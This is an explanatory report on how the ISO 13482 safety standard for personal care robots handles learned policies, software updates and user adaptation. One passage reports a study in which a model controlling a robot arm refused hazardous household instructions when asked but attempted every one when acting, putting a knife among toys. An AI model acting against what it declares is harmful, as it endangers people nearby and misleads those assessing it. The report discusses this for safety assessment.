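# Can personal care robot safety standards accommodate learned and adaptive behavior?

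## What does ISO 13482 require, and where does it assume a fixed design?

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, which are non-medical robots that help people directly in daily life, for example by fetching water, steadying someone as they walk or carrying a passenger. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in February 2014. Compliance is voluntary, although European machinery law gives manufacturers a reason to comply. *Personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from the British standards body BSI, describes ISO 13482 as the first internationally recognized safety standard for the field.

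ISO 13482 uses the usual method of machine safety. A manufacturer looks for everything about the robot that could hurt someone, removes each hazard by design or guards against it, and shows by tests and analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. This works well for a robot that behaves the same way in the home as it did in the laboratory. But manufacturers now train neural networks to produce part of a robot's behavior and update the software on robots customers already own, and some robots adjust to the person they help. Whether such robots fit under the standard depends first on the 2014 text and on what the draft second edition changes.

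### Which robots it covers

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers three types in particular. A mobile servant robot travels around and handles objects or exchanges information. A physical assistant robot supplements or augments a person's abilities. Some fasten to the body, such as exoskeletons, and others can be freely held and released by the user, such as powered walking aids. A person carrier robot transports people. The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying and water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices and military robots.

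A robot's category depends more on its purpose than on its construction. In its application guidelines for the standard (ISO/TR 23482-2), ISO (2019) gives the example of a wearable robot that counts as a medical robot when it compensates for a patient's disability, and as a physical assistant robot when it helps a medical worker move a patient. A machine that serves meals and dispenses medication belongs to both categories, and its maker must consider both sets of standards.

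ISO 13482 is a type-C machine safety standard, which means it covers one kind of machine. Type-A standards set out principles for all machinery (the main one is ISO 12100, on risk assessment), and type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops, across many machines. A type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from these general standards. Where it has no provision on some matter, as is usually the case for learned behavior, the manufacturer falls back on the general rules.

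### From hazard to proof

Clause 4 of ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to carry out the risk assessment set out in ISO 12100. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a manufacturer can reduce it by making mistakes either rarer or less harmful. An annex lists typical hazards, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so the manufacturer must carry out its own hazard identification "for each design". ISO 13482 lists eight matters that need particular attention. The first is the uncertainty of the robot's autonomous decisions and the hazards that could follow from wrong ones, so the 2014 committee clearly expected robots to make some wrong decisions. Others include differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, normal but unexpected robot movements, people or pets that jump into the robot's path, uncertainty about the objects a servant robot has to handle,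 and variation in human anatomy.

The measures then follow in a fixed order of priority. Suppose a servant robot carries hot tea across the living room of a frail woman who has a dog. Inherently safe design comes first, and it depends on how the machine is built. A light arm, rounded edges, a lidded cup and motors too weak to push anyone over all help, whatever the software does.

Protective measures come next, to address the danger that construction could not remove. The standard defines a "safeguarded space" around the robot. When the sensors detect a person, an animal or valuable property in this space, the robot must respond with a safety-related function, such as slowing down, changing its path, limiting its force or stopping. The last measure is information for use, which consists of markings, a user manual and a service manual. From these, the woman's family might learn that the robot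 must not work near an unguarded staircase.

Some risk remains after all this, and the manufacturer has to evaluate it and prove that it is acceptable. The evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification confirms that the robot meets its specified requirements, such as stopping within a stated distance from a stated speed. Validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. In the example, the stopping distance must be short enough for a woman who cannot step aside quickly.

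ISO 13482 gives limited numerical guidance on how hard a robot may strike a person before it causes pain or injury. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data existed on this, and left more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women to future editions. A manufacturer that takes limits from another source must show that they suit its own case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a similar burden for a kitchen robot, whose applicable requirements depend on its intended use and identified hazards, and whose assessment needs defined events, causal paths, observable signals and measurable limits. Success at the task does not establish safety, since a robot that delivers tea without spilling it may still have no reliable way of stopping when a dog runs in front of it.

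### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is one whose failure would immediately increase risk. Limiting the robot's speed is a safety function because, if it fails, the next collision may break a hip, whereas remembering whose cup is whose is not, because a mistake just sends the tea to the wrong person. Clause 6 of the standard covers safety functions for stopping, keeping within permitted spaces, controlling speed, sensing people and obstacles, keeping balance and limiting force.

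How reliable each one must be is expressed as a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e that comes from ISO 13849-1, the general standard on the safety-related parts of control systems. The designer works out the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Frail users push the answer upward on two of these counts, since they suffer worse injuries and have more trouble getting out of the way. Each level corresponds to a band of permitted dangerous failures per hour of operation:

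| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |

PL d allows a very low rate of dangerous failures per robot, but they add up across a fleet. Ten thousand robots running around the clock accumulate 87.6 million hours in a year. At PL d, a given safety function may fail dangerously roughly 9 to 88 times a year across the fleet. Most of those failures would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way at the time, but the figures give an idea of how much evidence a claim of PL d involves.

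The grade applies only to the safety function. A program that plans the route to the kitchen needs no performance level as long as something separate, and properly graded, limits the speed and stops the robot in time. The manufacturer can therefore use a learned planner, but this becomes harder if the planner itself is relied on to keep people safe. ISO's guidelines list obstacle avoidance and speed control as possible safety functions. A neural network that performed obstacle avoidance as a safety function would have to meet the same demands as a hard-wired stop circuit, which the functional safety rules on AI make difficult. Under the guidelines, a robot can also reach a safe state, in which it presents no impending hazard, without a protective stop. It can instead adjust its speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is near it.

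### Three kinds of change

"Learning" in a robot can mean several things, which pose quite different problems for a standard. ISO/TR 22100-5, a report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2021), divides the process into training, in which a control system acquires its expected behavior, and inference, in which it operates autonomously using that behavior. The key question for safety assessment is when training stops.

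A learned policy is a control program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions and that engineers train instead of writing by hand. It is a *frozen policy* if its parameters never change after release. Every robot of that model then runs the same program that the laboratory tested.

An *over-the-air update* is a software or policy change that the manufacturer sends to robots already in use. The manufacturer may have retrained the grasping policy on another year of data or only fixed a fault in the battery display. Either way, one version replaces another at a definite moment, and someone decided to make the change.

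*User adaptation* is a change in the robot's behavior during use to fit a particular person. For example, a walking aid may learn how much support its user needs at each phase of a step. This change has no release date. It happens in the home, using data about one person's body, so two robots that were identical when they left the factory gradually come to behave differently.

| | When the behavior changes | What brings the change about | Does the laboratory's test still describe the robot in the home? |
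|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Before release only | Training by the manufacturer | Yes, as far as the program goes |
| Over-the-air update | At definite moments after sale | A new version from the manufacturer | Until the first relevant update |
| User adaptation | During use | The robot's own program, working on data from one person | On the first day, and less surely afterwards |

A product can combine all three. Much behavior that looks adaptive, however, belongs in none of these rows. A robot that slows down as someone approaches, for example, changes its behavior from one second to the next but follows a fixed rule. ISO 13482 runs into trouble when the rule itself changes, but it easily accommodates behavior under a fixed rule because its definitions allow a safeguarded space to be static or dynamic and to vary with the robot's changing shape.

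### Where the fixed design comes in

ISO 13482 does not forbid learning. Its scope excludes some robots because of their speed, the medium they operate in or their purpose, but none because of how their programs were produced. The standard's definition of a robot requires a degree of autonomy, which means performing intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A neural network can do this as well as hand-written code. Neither the definitions nor the risk assessment clause excludes a learned policy, and no clause heading in the rest of the standard indicates a ban. ISO's decision to publish guidance on applying ISO 12100 to machine learning also suggests that learning is permitted, because clause 4 of ISO 13482 requires the risk assessment set out in ISO 12100.

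The clause most relevant to learned and adaptive behavior is 5.12, which covers hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. According to ISO, the standard assumes that autonomy in personal care robots is still low and often limited to simple decisions, so the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously. Users bear no responsibility for harm from autonomous decisions when using the robot as intended. The manufacturer must judge carefully which decisions the robot can make on its own without unacceptable risk, and clause 5.12 offers further guidance on that judgment. *Robots & Risk*, a consultancy's guide, summarizes the requirement as reducing the chances of bad decisions. It gives the example of a person carrier robot, which should ensure its passenger is correctly seated before it moves off and should stop only where the passenger can safely get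 out.

None of this depends on how the robot reaches its decisions. The hazard is the same whether a manufacturer checks that the passenger is seated with a pressure switch or with a camera and a neural network, but the proof differs. An engineer using the switch can state the condition for moving off in one line and test it. In a neural network, that condition is spread over millions of parameters, and the engineer has to decide which passengers, cushions, blankets and lighting conditions make up a fair test.

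The standard's supporting documents give little detail on that question. Clause 5.12 fills about one page of the 2014 edition, compared with about eight for hazards due to robot motion. The companion report on test methods, ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020), devotes a chapter to the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions, but the chapter's only specific test is for object identification. That test has a principle, an apparatus and a procedure, but no heading for pass/fail criteria, unlike the tests for noise, surface temperature and static stability. Identifying an object is also very different from deciding when to let go of a person's arm. The report warns that, at the time of publication, its methods had not been widely used or evaluated, and that a shortage of test facilities had prevented formal comparisons between laboratories.

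Clause 5.16 covers localization and navigation errors. The standard allows a manufacturer to confine a mobile robot by software limits defined in an internal map. If the robot's estimate of its own position is off by half a metre, so is the boundary at the top of the stairs. No manufacturer knows the floor plan of every customer's home, so a home robot that navigates by map has to acquire the map after sale. In this one respect, the method already copes with information that did not exist when the laboratory did its tests, because the laboratory tests the mapping and localization procedure, which stays the same while the map changes. User adaptation might be treated in the same way, by testing the process that does the adapting, but the standard offers no test for it.

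A rule about change over time would belong in Clause 7, on verification and validation, but that clause takes up less than a page. The standard's definitions of the two terms matter more. Verification uses evidence to confirm that a robot has fulfilled specified requirements, and validation does the same for a specific intended use. Both therefore refer to a robot that has a definite form when it is assessed. Likewise, the test sample must be representative of the target design, and the manufacturer draws conclusions from it about every robot it sells.

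No clause of ISO 13482 explicitly forbids the robot to change, but the standard's method assumes a fixed design. The manufacturer identifies hazards for a design, adopts measures for that design, and tests a representative sample before the product goes on sale. Once a robot in someone's home runs a different program from the tested sample, the test results no longer support conclusions about that robot.

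ISO 13482 does allow for some change over a robot's life. Its introduction offers guidance for the integration, installation and use of robots "during their full life cycle". The standard defines the operator as the person designated to make parameter and program changes, among other tasks, so the committee did expect somebody to alter the program of a robot in service. It also covers wear, in a clause on insufficient durability. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional accident in which a care robot raises no alarm when its elderly owner falls in her kitchen. A cleaner had wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, almost certainly damaging its sensors, and a failing network connection also contributed. The robot had drifted away from its tested condition without learning anything. ISO's method for measuring the voltage on parts that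 users can touch also accounts for wear, since the laboratory runs the test once on a new robot and again on one that has been through a lifetime's worth of use cycles.

A laboratory can age a robot in advance because robots wear in predictable ways, so one worn sample can represent all later worn robots. No equivalent sample exists for a walking aid that will spend three years adapting to a man with Parkinson's disease, because it would have adapted differently to another user.

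The guidelines contain one rule for altered software, which is only advice because ISO put it in a note in a technical report. If a robot's design allows its software to be altered, the manufacturer specifies the limits of use and selects the applicable standards accordingly. If someone alters the software beyond those limits, the party responsible for the alteration conducts a new risk assessment under ISO 12100 or another applicable standard. The note's example is the use of a non-medical robot for a medical task. An over-the-air update that replaces the whole grasping policy does not necessarily exceed the limits of use if the robot still fetches cups in the same homes, even though every movement of the arm may be different. One could reasonably argue that the new policy amounts to a new design, and that clause 4 requires hazard identification for each design. I expect a cautious test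 laboratory to favor that reading, but none of the standard's definitions marks the point at which a changed program becomes a new design.

The three kinds of change therefore affect the assumption of a fixed design differently. A frozen policy formally satisfies it, but its behavior is harder to specify and test. An over-the-air update breaks the assumption at a known moment, when the manufacturer could stop and reassess the robot if a rule defined when to do so. User adaptation has no such moment. It also has no equivalent of the operator in the 2014 definitions, the person designated to change parameters, because the parameters change in response to the user, for example as an old man's gait changes.

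*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) found very little regulation written for autonomous domestic robots. It listed ISO 13482 among the relevant standards but described regulatory oversight of these robots as unclear, because the standards people appealed to were written for software, robots or medical appliances. It also considered a home robot whose owner requests a new behavior that conflicts with regulations, and assigned the choice of whether to adopt the behavior to a separate layer of the robot's decision-making. ISO 13482 does not provide for such a layer and leaves the choice to the manufacturer's judgment before sale.

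### What the second edition changes

In 2019, ISO predicted that personal care robots would become more autonomous, and that the clause on autonomous decisions was therefore likely to grow in future revisions.

According to BSI's *Robotics*, a notice of the project to revise ISO 13482, the service robot market was at an early stage in 2014, so the first edition paid too little attention to hazards specific to each type of robot, and some of its requirements did not reflect what the available robot parts could do. The new edition was to draw on manufacturers' experience of certification and set realistic requirements for each type of robot. The notice does not give learning as a reason for the revision.

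ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft sent to national bodies for a vote between August and November 2024, has a wider scope than its predecessor. It covers professional as well as personal service robots, whether stationary, mobile or wearable. It drops the requirements for carrying people, gives wearable robots their own clause, and adds material on cyber security, data protection and robots that use elevators.

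Clause 4.12 now covers autonomous decisions and actions. It has separate subclauses for inherently safe design, protective measures, information for use, and verification and validation, so the manufacturer has to address this hazard at each step and finish with evidence specific to it. That suits a learned policy better than a general duty to test the robot would. But the clause is still about a page long, so the expansion that ISO foresaw in 2019 has not come, at least in length. A page leaves little room to explain how to verify a neural network's decisions.

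Safety functions received far more attention in the draft. The 2014 edition covered required safety performance in about two pages of clause 6, and all its annexes were informative, meaning advisory. The draft has a normative Annex C on safety function performance, which is about 17 pages long and binding on anyone who claims to comply. Clause 6.1 of the draft has subclauses on determining severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance, and another annex contains a worked example. These changes tighten the demands on the graded functions that surround a robot's ordinary behavior. They help a manufacturer that wants to put fixed limits around a learned controller by providing firmer rules for the limits, but the draft has no comparable rules for the controller itself.

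Clause 6.15, on cyber security and data privacy, comes closest to addressing software updates. One of its subclauses concerns measures for managing access privileges and the stability of operation. Safe updating requires control over who can change a robot's software, because an attacker who could send a policy to ten thousand care robots would be a serious hazard. But access control only restricts who can send an update, and an authentic update from the manufacturer can still make the robot grip too hard.

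The draft's contents pages list no clause on machine learning, software updates or adaptation to a user, and the foreword lists none of them among the main changes. The standards required to apply the draft include none on artificial intelligence. They do include a technical specification on safety-related sensors used to protect people, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. That edition absorbed most of a separate standard on validating safety-related control systems, as ISO (2026) explains in the draft revision of that separate standard. The second edition of ISO 13482 will therefore bring in more detailed rules for validating safety functions.

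ISO may have changed details since the vote. It registered a final draft of the second edition for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and its page for that edition lists it as a draft in the approval phase that will replace the 2014 edition. Serbia's national register lists the 2014 edition as the published standard. However, the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" and on how software and AI influence safety. The notice is weak evidence that the new edition has been published, but it suggests that certifiers expect it soon and expect their customers to ask about AI. The 2014 edition is the safer reference for now.

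Rules on learning might also come from two other standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft as of April 2026, is to become a type-B standard for requirements shared by service and industrial robots, both of which now commonly use learned control. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a safety standard for household robots, reached public comment in January 2026. If either standard covers learned policies or updates, ISO 13482 would take precedence only where its provisions differ, and its clause headings list no provisions on these subjects.

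## What does a learned policy break in that method?

A frozen policy formally satisfies ISO 13482's assumption of a fixed design, but an assessor still has to decide whether it is safe. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) describes a typical third-party assessment as a review of the design documents or source code, followed by practical experiments on the robot. With a hand-written controller, the assessor can read the code to learn which conditions matter, and a modest number of trials can then confirm that the robot behaves as written. A learned policy gives the assessor very little to read, so nearly all the evidence has to come from trials, and the assessor has to choose those trials without readable code, which is the best guide to what to test.

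### How engineers train a policy

In imitation learning, a common training method, a person guides the robot through a task by remote control, perhaps several hundred times, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average of L(π(oᵢ), aᵢ) over all recorded moments i, where oᵢ is the sensor reading, aᵢ is the person's command, π(oᵢ) is the network's command and L measures the difference between the two commands. This formula has no term for harm. The robot moves gently because the demonstrator did, and the recordings contain little information about how to act in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

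In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a program scores the results. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the expected total score. The scoring rule is closer to a specification, since an engineer wrote it, but it scores outcomes without specifying how the robot should achieve them. A rule that adds points for arriving quickly and subtracts points for collisions also determines how much saved time offsets a collision, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

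Vision-language-action models (VLAs) map a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", directly to motion. Engineers usually take a network already trained on large collections of images and text and train it further on robot recordings. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* describes three stages of training: pretraining gives the model general habits of behavior, supervised training makes that behavior executable on a robot, and reinforcement learning improves it using the outcomes of the robot's actions. A care robot's manufacturer might carry out only the later stages, on a model that another company pretrained with data the manufacturer has never seen.

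Training produces a file of parameters. An engineer could read every number in it without learning what the robot will do when a dog runs past. In *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Hsu (2026) attributes the difficulty to safety frameworks designed for deterministic systems in controlled environments. The uncontrolled environment seems to be the bigger problem. A frozen network can be fully deterministic and give the same command for the same image every time, but in a home the same image hardly ever recurs. The assessor needs a statement of correct behavior that is much shorter than a list of what the robot does in every situation, and training does not produce one.

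A manufacturer can still write requirements for the robot as a whole, for example that the gripper must never close on a hand. The survey *Physical AI* points to System-Theoretic Process Analysis as a way to find such requirements. This method examines controllers, commands and feedback to identify unsafe control actions, but it cannot guarantee a complete list. The survey also holds that evidence about a learned policy covers only a component, and that conformity with a standard has to be assessed for the integrated robot. An assessor can therefore still test the finished robot against its requirements, but can no longer trace a requirement to the part of the program that fulfills it.

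### A person on the floor

Suppose an elderly man has fallen in his hallway and lies there under a dressing gown when his servant robot comes around the corner.

In a conventional design, a laser scanner watches a zone in front of the robot, and a rule in the code applies the brakes when anything enters it. The assessor can measure the scanner's height, which matters because a beam 30 cm above the floor may pass over someone lying flat. The required depth of the zone follows from the stopping distance, vt + v²/2a, for speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a. At 0.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.48 m. For standard test pieces, Memmesheimer and colleagues point to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which describes dark cylinders that represent a standing and a lying person and reflect only 2% to 6% of the light.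 For personal care robots, ISO (2020) has published methods for testing the distance of a protective stop and whether a robot stops before raised or sunken ground.

A learned planner that steers from camera images has no zone or threshold to inspect. It may avoid chairs and table legs well because the training recordings were full of them, but drive over the dressing gown because the recordings also contained rugs. The test piece loses much of its value too. A dark cylinder can stand in for a person when the sensor is a laser scanner, because the scanner's detection depends on size and reflectivity. A network trained on photographs may respond to different features, so a robot that stops for the cylinder might not stop for the man.

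Under ISO 13482, the collision is a hazard due to robot motion (clause 5.10), and its cause is an incorrect autonomous decision (clause 5.12). Clause 5.16, on localization and navigation errors, fits less well, because the robot's estimate of its position may be correct.

### Two similar bottles

A robot has to fetch fruit cordial from a shelf that also holds a similarly shaped bottle of descaler. A conventional design separates identification from movement. A scanner reads a code on the bottle, the program compares it with a list, and the arm moves only if they match. An assessor can read the list, then cover the code or swap the bottles and check whether the arm stays still.

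A VLA need not have any such step. It can turn the picture and the sentence directly into motion, and the robot reaches for the descaler as smoothly as it would for the cordial. *NarrativeFlow* (2026), which presents a model of this type, analyzes 100 cases in which the model did worse than an earlier one. In one, the model was told to place a spatula just behind an eggplant but generated the motion for grasping the eggplant. Checking whether the model could recognize an eggplant would not have revealed this fault.

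The hazard of handing over the wrong bottle falls almost entirely under clause 5.12, because the arm can do so while staying within every speed and force limit. ISO's test for object identification is of limited use here because it depends on being able to test identification separately.

Asking the model whether it would carry out an instruction is no substitute, because its answer may not match its behavior. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a general-purpose model controlled a low-cost robot arm and received hazardous household instructions, such as putting a knife in a basket of toys. It attempted the task in all 15 trials. Four attempts completed the harm, and the other 11 failed because the manipulation was too hard. When the experimenters showed it the same camera images before the first movement and asked about the instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all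 15 harmless instructions used for comparison. During the trials, the model mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 control calls but mentioned grasping in 95% of them. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a difference between the model's answers and its actions. A higher success rate would also be worse here, since a more capable arm would probably have completed more of the tasks and done more damage.

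### A spoon and a sleeve

In the third case, the robot touches the person on purpose. A conventional feeding aid can bring the spoon to a fixed point a few centimeters from the user's mouth and wait for her to lean forward. The assessor checks the stopping point, the speed, and the force on her lips if she leans too far. The assessor can use the procedure in ISO's test report for force control in intended and unintended contact.

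A learned policy can put the spoon in a user's mouth, which helps someone who cannot lean forward. It has to choose when to insert and withdraw the spoon, depending on whether the user has swallowed, wants to speak or is about to cough. An assessor can still measure the force, but has no written condition for "ready for the next mouthful" to check the robot's behavior against. The training demonstrations are unlikely to help much with choking, because a competent carer stops feeding before it happens.

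Dressing adds cloth, which hides the arm from the camera and folds differently each time. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAs with and without additional pretraining and reports the largest gaps on objects that change shape. If that holds for clothing, a dressing robot's competence depends heavily on its training history, which is hard to determine by inspecting the finished product. A learned policy can also come close to completing a task and still fail. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on tasks that included sitting down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven of eight episodes, and in seven it got within 20 cm and performed a sitting action, but it never ended up seated. A similar failure with a sleeve could twist a stiff shoulder.

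In the 2014 edition, clause 5.10 on robot motion again covers the physical harm. The 2024 draft has a subclause on physical contact during human-robot interaction and defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. A spoon touching the lips would then be allowed contact, so the remaining hazard is its timing, which is again a matter of autonomous decisions.

### Hazards without a fault

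None of the three robots is broken. The automotive industry has a standard for this situation, ISO 21448:2022, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It deals with hazards that arise from a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example is a car that brakes hard for a shadow on the road. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if nobody thought of people lying in hallways, or in performance, if the engineers did think of them but the network misses them in poor light. A *triggering condition* is the feature of the situation that exposes the weakness, such as the dressing gown.

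A learned policy can give a dangerous command when every component is working, and performance levels do not measure that risk. To show that a safety function meets its required level, designers calculate its rate of dangerous failures, mainly from data on how often components fail and how reliably the system detects those failures, and compare it with the permitted rate. In the hallway, the camera delivers a sharp picture, the processor does its arithmetic correctly and the motors carry out the command, so the robot would drive into the man even if the rate of component faults were zero. Redundancy, the usual remedy for faults, does not help if the second processor runs the same network, because both will compute the same wrong command.

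Hand-written programs have functional insufficiencies too. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes a hypothetical humanoid robot following a powered wheelchair through an airport. Following its social rules, the humanoid touches the shoulder of a person who is blocking its way. The person turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws its arms forward to recover and hits a passer-by. Its compliant control makes the arm bounce back, and the recoil sends the robot toward the wheelchair. The wheelchair jerks forward to protect its occupant and rolls over an elderly person's foot. Every function in this sequence works as intended. An assessor with the written rules could at least work through the sequence on paper, which is much harder when the rules exist only as a learned policy's parameters.

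The difficulty of foreseeing such situations is not new. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) already considered it problematic to show that a manufacturer had identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards of an autonomous mobile robot. ISO 21448 addresses this difficulty by sorting scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to deal with known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through analysis and extensive driving. Clause 5.12 of ISO 13482 covers much the same kind of hazard without this method, and the 2024 draft does not list ISO 21448 among the standards needed to apply it. A manufacturer could choose to use the method, but would have to work out household scenarios in place of traffic ones.

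### Why good test results may not carry over

A policy is trained in one set of situations and used in another, a difference engineers call *distribution shift*. A low error rate on recordings kept out of training is evidence of how the policy will perform in situations that arise in the same way as those recordings did. It is much weaker evidence of how the policy will perform in a home with darker rooms, a patterned carpet and a user who moves differently from the laboratory staff.

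A policy trained by imitation can also produce the shift itself, because each small mistake takes it into a situation that the demonstrator avoided. Suppose it issues 20 commands a second for ten seconds, or 200 in all, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the robot recovers at once from every mistake, it makes 0.2 wrong commands per task on average. If it never recovers from the first mistake, so that every later command is also wrong, the average is about 19. Real policies fall between the two, and an error rate measured on recordings cannot show where, because the human always corrected mistakes during the recordings.

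A neural network's sensitivity to small changes in its input causes a related problem. An assessor who has measured a robot's braking distance at two speeds can estimate it for the speeds in between, because braking distance changes smoothly with speed. ISO's test report also directs laboratories to test under worst-case operating conditions where applicable. For brakes, that means a full load at top speed on a downhill slope, but nobody can identify a neural network's worst case in advance. Researchers have known for more than a decade how to change a network's answer completely by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. In a home, a change of light or a new towel can have the same effect unintentionally.

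*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) tests the effect of a new towel by comparing a policy called VINE with a baseline on placing sponges and towels, first in familiar colors and then in new ones. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests a wider range of changes in a laboratory benchmark with real robots. Seven models completed more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each. The VLA-REPLICA figures below are for ACT, a relatively small imitation-learning policy.

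| Policy and task | What changed | Success, familiar conditions | Success, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, sponge | Pink to yellow | 60% | 55% |
| Baseline, towel | Yellow to green | 45% | 30% |
| VINE, sponge | Pink to yellow | 75% | 65% |
| VINE, towel | Yellow to green | 55% | 55% |
| ACT, several household tasks | Conditions outside the training data | 18% | 8% |

The baseline lost a third of its successes when the towel's color changed, even though color has no bearing on how to pick up a towel. VINE lost none on the same task, so better training can reduce the effect. The gap in the ACT result could be due to chance, because it rests on only five runs per task. Towel folding fell from two successes in five to none, while placing a bowl on a coaster rose from none to one, so an assessor could not have predicted either change from the average.

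A more basic problem with averages is that an overall success rate weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs in the test, so it can hide failures in rare situations. If a person is lying on the floor in one hallway trip out of 10,000, a robot that hits the person every time lowers its average by only 0.01 percentage points. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) shows how widely success rates can vary between tasks on an inexpensive robot arm. The ACT policy averaged 33.75%, from success rates of 75%, 0%, 10% and 50% on four tasks. Every policy did well at moving a pen (70% to 95%) and nearly always failed at sorting objects by color (0% to 10%), a task similar to the problem of the two bottles.

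*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends choosing benchmarks by hazard and recording, for each intolerable hazard, who could be hurt, in what scenario, and which test covers it. It also proposes reporting the share of critical hazards for which the robot has a barrier that works independently of the learned policy. For the remaining hazards, the evidence has to come from the policy's own behavior. *Embodied AI* (2025) says this evidence is increasingly statistical because repeatable and exhaustive tests do not suit robots in open, changing environments. Deciding how much statistical evidence a safety claim needs is a separate problem, and it is severe for learned safety functions.

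### Tests outside the training conditions

The best-known test in unfamiliar homes comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In April 2025 it reported running its VLA π0.5 on mobile robots in three homes absent from the training data, where they put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. The company scored the share of steps completed, so partly finished tasks earned credit. Its account of the failures is more useful to an assessor than the scores. The robots could not open some drawers with unfamiliar handles, sometimes blocked their own view of a spill with the arm that was supposed to wipe it, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. Most of these failures are harmless, but an arm that hides a spill could also hide a person's hand.

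These trials show that a policy can do useful work in a home it has never encountered. Later benchmarks show that success depends heavily on the task. π0.5 had the highest overall success rate in the SO-101 tests, but no policy exceeded 10% on their color-sorting task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general robot policies on tasks that need common sense, without additional training for those tasks, and no policy reached 30% on any of them. None succeeded at object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of view, because the policies could not use earlier observations. A care robot with this weakness may behave as though a toddler who crawled behind the sofa has left the room.

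Policies of quite different design also failed in the same ways in this benchmark. All of them had their final training on the same collection of robot recordings, DROID, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* suggests that the shared data are the cause. A redundant network from another supplier may therefore miss the first network's mistakes if both learned from the same recordings.

Larger general-purpose models do not yet remove the problem. On manipulation tasks from 13 sources, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* records 76 successes in 182 attempts for OpenAI's Astra (42%) and 45 for Anthropic's Fable (25%), counting nine missing records as failures. Better training helps. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, the model with additional pretraining scored 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions, against 47.5% for the model without it, although each task had only ten runs and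 the score gave credit for partial completion. Such progress will make home robots more useful and probably make their failures rarer. But it alone does not show an assessor which failures remain, and rarer failures are harder to find in a test of ordinary length.

### Pedestrians and bystanders

A robot's operating conditions also include the people around it, some of whom never agreed to its presence. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that ISO 13482:2014 cannot guarantee safety in public spaces because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They say the standard implicitly assumes that a public space presents the same hazards as a household or an office, and that it leaves out three properties of public spaces: crowds, social norms (including the distances people keep from one another) and people's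 misbehavior. They would accept either an amended ISO 13482 or a new standard.

Their criticism applies to any mobile robot, but it matters more for learned ones. In a dense crowd, contact may be unavoidable, and the companion paper on crowds suggests it may even be desirable, so that the robot moves with the flow. A robot that simply stopped whenever someone was near would be stuck in the middle of the station. This gives manufacturers a good reason to train navigation on examples of how people move, since social norms are easier to demonstrate than to write down. But it also means an assessor has no written norm to check the robot against. Misbehavior is harder to train for, because the data is unlikely to include many examples of teenagers pushing a robot around for fun.

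Existing test procedures do not fill the gap. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that most come from industry and assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. Their safety experts had to adapt industrial procedures to test robots in a library, a park and an underpass. The researchers also warn of indirect harm, such as a litter-collecting robot picking up somebody's medical supplies or knocking over a charcoal grill. They are less dismissive of ISO 13482 than Salvini and colleagues, and see it as a possible safety standard for public spaces.

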